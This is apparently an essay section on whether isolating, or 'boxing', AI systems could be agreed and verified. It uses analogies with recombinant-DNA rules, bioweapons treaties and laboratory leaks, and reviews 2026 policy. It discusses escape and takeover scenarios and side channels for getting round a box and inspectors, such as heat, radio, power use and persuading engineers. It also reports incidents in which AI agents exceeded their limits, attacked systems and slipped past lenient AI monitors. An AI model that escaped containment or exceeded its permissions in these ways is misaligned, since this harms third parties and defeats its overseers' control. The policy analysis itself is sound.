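The incidents of 2026 included failures of that sort. Hugging Face stopped its attackers, and the open-source maintainer rejected Mythos 5's malicious code. In both cases the outside world coped with AI that had exceeded its limits. But this is weak evidence about a more capable system, because the agents were mostly trying to finish a test and weren't trying to survive, spread or avoid being switched off.

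*Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) analyses "weaker-link" goods, a broader class in which Hirshleifer's weakest-link good is the extreme. In general, the lowest contributions to such a good matter most, but the others still count. If protection from AI works this way, a careful developer's box is worth having even when another developer has none, because it leaves the world one less system to deal with.

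Whether S1 holds probably depends most on how quickly an escaped AI could become more powerful. Sotala and Yampolskiy distinguish a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less, from a "soft takeoff", which is slow enough for people to respond as it happens. In a hard takeoff, one unboxed AGI would be enough to take control, so it would hardly matter how many projects could have built another later. In a soft takeoff, many projects would have time to build AGIs, but any single escape would be easier to survive. The social argument is strongest between these extremes, when other projects have time to catch up but the world doesn't have time to recover from an escape.

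A safe leader might also protect everyone else. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss proposals for AGIs that police one another and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that the first team with a safe question-answering AGI could use it to prevent the creation of others. Protection on a smaller scale is already possible against software flaws. If open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, defenders with access to the best closed models have that long to find and fix flaws before anyone can exploit them with an open model of the same ability. AISI warns that the lag has shortened, which leaves defenders less time to prepare.

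Protection by a leader is a best-shot good, since one strong protector would be enough for everybody. This avoids the weakest-link problem, but Hirshleifer found that best-shot goods are the ones people are most likely to undersupply, because each can hope that somebody else will provide them. The protecting AGI would also need sound values of its own. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that even a network of AGIs might lose to a single more sophisticated one. A leader that wanted its AGI to watch other projects, repair their victims' computers or stop an attack in progress would have to connect it to the outside world, and so could no longer keep it in a box.

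## Could isolation be agreed and checked?

The last premise of the social argument, S4, is that nobody can make every developer comply. The best counterexample comes from biology. In 1974, scientists paused a promising kind of research because they feared it might be dangerous, and when they resumed it, nearly all of them followed containment rules.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

A year earlier, biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from, say, a tumour virus might escape the laboratory and infect people. In April 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg led a US National Academy of Sciences committee on the problem. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, the committee recommended a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, a committee at the National Institutes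 of Health (NIH) to draft guidelines, and a conference. All three happened. Eugene Russo recalled 25 years later that Berg's group had called for an international moratorium, and as far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere observed it.

About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with graded containment. The conference's *Summary Statement* (Berg and colleagues, 1975) set out four grades. Minimal-risk experiments required only lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench. High-risk ones required air locks, showers, low air pressure to keep air flowing inwards, and treatment of all waste. The participants also agreed to defer a few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous microbes.

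Berg and colleagues expected more from "biological barriers" than from walls. These barriers were host bacteria too delicate to survive in nature, and DNA carriers that could not spread to other hosts. The detailed guidelines that the NIH issued in 1976 required that, in one grade of host, no more than one in 100 million copies of the foreign DNA survive outside special laboratory conditions. So the biologists were aiming to keep leakage below a stated limit.

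A rough AI equivalent of a biological barrier would be a model with encrypted weights that only certain chips can run. If the model copied itself out, the copy would not run on other chips. But this would not stop the model from influencing people through its messages, a risk biologists did not face with bacteria.

The NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants, which paid for much of the country's biomedical research. An institution that ignored the rules could lose its funding. The guidelines did not bind private companies. Several bills in Congress would have extended them to everyone, but none passed. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made them compulsory within the city.

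A few scientists broke the rules. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was competing to copy the rat gene for insulin and used a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they had destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and the story came out in *Science* that September. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval and lost some of his NIH funding.

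### Why it held

Few laboratories had the skills for the work in 1974, and most of them depended on public money. Scientists had to publish to get credit, so they could hardly benefit from a forbidden experiment without revealing it. The work also did not yet offer much profit.

US guidelines on recombinant DNA required the highest grade of laboratory for copying the human insulin gene, so in 1978 a Harvard team flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, to use one. After weeks of work there, they found that contamination had led them to copy the rat gene, which they had already copied before. Meanwhile, scientists working with the new company Genentech had made human insulin using DNA built by chemists, which largely avoided the strictest rules.

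In *Nature* in 2008, Berg advised scientists in public institutions to agree on rules for a new technology as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the field.

By that standard, it is late for AI. There are still few enough frontier developers for a meeting of Asilomar's size, but they spend private money, can profit from a model without publishing anything about it, and are competing for an enormous market. The closest equivalent to a grant that a government could withhold is probably a supply of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make.

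It also helped that the danger turned out to be much smaller than people had feared. The NIH relaxed its rules repeatedly from 1978 onwards, so nobody found out how long scientists would have put up with the original ones. An agreement to isolate AI, by contrast, would have to get stricter as the models improved.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that looked after the treaty, was already building the largest biological weapons programme in history. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that officially made vaccines and medicines.

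The convention had no inspectors. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but they learned the size of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

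Inspectors would have struggled because a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and it fits in an ordinary building. Negotiators later spent years on an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and partly because it wanted to protect commercial secrets. AI developers would probably raise both objections.

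### Leaks from laboratories with rules

Even if everyone signs an isolation agreement and means to keep it, leaks could still happen. Laboratories that work with dangerous viruses are close to this situation, and viruses still escape from them.

After the SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, the virus infected laboratory workers three times within a year. A student in Singapore caught it from contaminated samples while working on a different virus. A researcher in Taiwan caught it while cleaning up a spill in a laboratory of the highest safety grade. In Beijing, scientists had taken what they thought was inactivated virus into an ordinary laboratory. The outbreak there infected nine people, and the mother of one of the researchers died.

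The 2007 leak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright, in southern England, is a closer match for AI because two organisations shared the containment. A government-funded institute and a vaccine company, Merial, sent waste through the same drains to a final treatment plant. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from the old pipes into the soil, and that vehicles had then carried the soil off the site. The virus infected animals on eight farms. Both organisations held government licences. People on the site had known for years that the drains were in poor condition, but had not agreed who would pay to replace them.

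The rules in these cases were mostly sound. They failed where a sample was mislabelled, a clean-up was rushed or responsibility for a pipe was shared. No treaty can eliminate such mistakes, but it can require people to report them so that other laboratories can check for the same fault.

### What an inspector would have to see

Nuclear inspectors mostly keep track of a substance. Uranium can't be in two places at once, so they can weigh it, seal the containers and leave cameras behind. In AI, the nearest equivalent is computing hardware. Suppose that training a model takes 10²⁶ operations, and that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but is usefully busy only 40% of the time. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the developer needs

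10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. A satellite can photograph the building, and the electricity company knows about the load.

Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it. A terabyte of weights fits in the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so two ordinary AI servers can hold it. These would fit in a cupboard and be too small to identify in satellite images. An inspector might therefore be fairly sure of finding every project that could train a new frontier model, but have little hope of finding every copy of an existing one.

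After finding the machines, the inspector still has to know what each one connects to, what the model has permission to do, and whether any of this changes after the visit. Someone can alter a network setting in seconds. Even the owner may not know whether a model is isolated. Anthropic and its partner both wrongly believed for months that their test machines were offline.

Spot checks would miss many attacks. At the rate Anthropic first found, about one attack in 23,500 runs, an inspector would have to examine about 70,000 randomly chosen runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Those attacks were accidents, and nobody was trying to hide them.

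### Six ways to check a data centre

The most detailed ideas for verification concern computing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation RAND, describe six largely independent ways one country could check another's use of thousands of advanced chips.

1. Security features inside the chips record what the chips are running.
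2. Devices on the network cables record samples of the traffic. Inspectors can then rerun the declared programs and see whether the results match.
3. Sensors outside the chips measure physical quantities such as power use, to catch work that the owner has not declared.
4. Employees can report cheating through protected channels.
5. Inspectors interview the staff.
6. Intelligence agencies look for hidden data centres.

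The first three are for sites a country has declared, while the other three can also reveal secret ones. Baker and colleagues note that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

The plan is meant for rules about what people compute, such as a limit on the size of training runs or a ban on releasing untested models, rather than for isolation. But the second method could cover part of isolation. If a rule barred a model under test from having any outside connection, a device on every cable leaving the building could show that nothing had crossed. Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway for much the same position.

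That would be a real check on the kind of failure that happened in 2026, at least in large declared data centres. It would not detect a signal sent through heat or radio, a persuasive answer read by an engineer, or the two servers in the cupboard.

The third verification method works only because a computer's power use depends on what it is doing, and a boxed AI might use that same effect to send a message. A developer who hid the effect completely would have a better box, but inspectors could no longer check it in this way. The inspectors' equipment also adds another opening, because it has to send its results somewhere.

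### AI as the inspector

In a 2009 paper on arms control and machine intelligence, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, suggested that AI could help enforce treaties. An AI inspector could read far more records than any team of people. Two rival governments could agree on its design beforehand and have it report only whether each side was complying, so neither would have to show its secrets to a foreign official.

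Anthropic has since tried the first half of this idea internally, on a small scale, by using Claude to search its test records for incidents. Claude searched far more records than people could have in the same time, but an earlier search that relied on an AI agent had missed an attack. An AI inspector might also accept another AI's excuses too readily, as some of Anthropic's monitors did.

Trust between governments would be harder. China is unlikely to accept an inspector trained by an American company, and the United States is unlikely to accept one trained by a Chinese company. They could build one together, but would then have to share methods that both regard as strategic. An inspector with access to every box in the world would also be a very attractive target, and a single flaw in it would affect every box.

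Sotala and Yampolskiy collected more general doubts about enforcement. The rules would have to apply in every country, which might require surveillance on a scale that the public would resist. The legal scholar John McGinnis and the economist James Miller argued that AGI would be much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons. Sotala and Yampolskiy countered that leading research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. So far they have been right about the frontier, because only a few companies can afford the computing, but McGinnis and Miller may still be right about developers a few years behind.

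### An argument about speed

In 2026, hardly anyone has been negotiating about isolation. The public argument is about how fast AI should advance.

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so, wording that Fortune called careful and slightly vague. They also described intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that the number of signers later reached 1,224 and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

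This strongly supports S4 at present, because the people who would have to use such tools agree that none exist. The letter contains no request for isolation.

The US government has been less interested. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that the United States could not pause because China would not (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But President Trump said he had not wanted to do much with China because America was ahead (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

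The failure to agree on a pause is only weak evidence that governments could not agree on isolated testing, which nobody seems to have proposed to them. A country that stops training gives up its lead, whereas one that tests its models offline loses some time and makes its tests somewhat less realistic. Each country would also benefit from isolating its own tests, since a model that escapes is likely to do some of its damage at home.

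### What the rules require

On 29 September, six American companies signed an agreement with President Trump that comes fairly close to covering isolation. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI of all kinds), companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, and ensure that the models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways", according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company may pursue this goal with a box, a filter or better training. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee are supposed to check that the company's controls work.

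The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies have since accepted some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. No date has been set for the auditors to finish. The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the leading companies already had guardrails against cyberattacks by their models, and that OpenAI's had failed.

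Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would rest on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. He considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Isolation is not one of the five principles, but the speed limit is partly similar, because it would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

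A Californian bill, SB 27, contains a similar wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, explain the rule in *Analyzing SB 27*. For a set period after a model's last change, a very large developer could train it, evaluate it, use it for safety and security, or serve it to customers, but could not use it to automate AI research. This is almost the reverse of a box, because millions of people outside the company could use the model while the company itself could not use it for that research. The bill is aimed at runaway growth of machine intelligence, and a model could attack someone else's computers without breaking this rule.

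California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. Each developer decides whether to use isolation. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), the sponsors of three state laws called the summer's incidents a warning shot.

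The European Union comes closest to asking developers to box their models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to keep the models secure. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Its measures against insider threats include sandboxing models to prevent them from copying themselves out. Developers may choose other measures that are equally effective, and signing the code is voluntary; Meta declined. The sandboxes are meant to protect the models' weights, but the models in the 2026 incidents did their damage without copying themselves out.

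Protecting weights is a popular aim elsewhere too. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law, which Quartz described in June, covered the security of weights and training infrastructure, with fines that would rise with repeated violations. Measures against theft also help to contain a model, but they address only one kind of escape.

China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The standards have not appeared yet, but they could cover isolation, since the life cycle includes development and testing.

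None of these texts clearly requires a developer to isolate a model from the outside world while building or testing it. The clearest commitment to do so is in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, which describes the company's own practice. The first step in managing a model during research is to contain it in a sandbox. This commitment binds only OpenAI, which can change it.

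### Who is left out

| Text | Force | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Every company except six, including Microsoft and Amazon |
| SB 53, California | Law | Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less, or no model above 10²⁶ operations |
| SB 27, California | Bill | Developers that spend $1 billion a year or less on frontier research |
| EU AI Act and code | Law with a voluntary code | Models that never reach the European market, and military systems |
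| Amodei's five principles | Proposal | Developers outside American law |
| China's standards | Announcement | Not yet known |

The Chinese developers near the frontier have not signed the accord, and neither American proposal would do much to control what they do in China. Several of them publish their weights, and nothing in the table would isolate a copy that someone has already downloaded.

The gap for military systems may be as serious. Governments tend to exempt their own security programmes from the rules they write for companies, and inspectors are least likely to enter those programmes. A government can sue or fine a company that leaves an AI unboxed, but when the Soviet Union broke a treaty it had helped to look after, nobody outside the country could prove it for more than a decade.

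A narrower agreement looks possible. The few frontier companies could agree to test dangerous abilities only on machines with no outside connection. The auditors they are about to hire, or embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes, could check compliance by sitting at one of the machines and trying to load a web page. The companies could write the rule into the minimum standards due in January. Following it would cost them little compared with what they spend on training, and it would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents.

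But such a rule would apply only to tests, whereas universal isolation requires every project to keep a dangerous AGI boxed for as long as it exists. The companies are building their models to be connected to customers' computers, and they intend to connect them after the tests.
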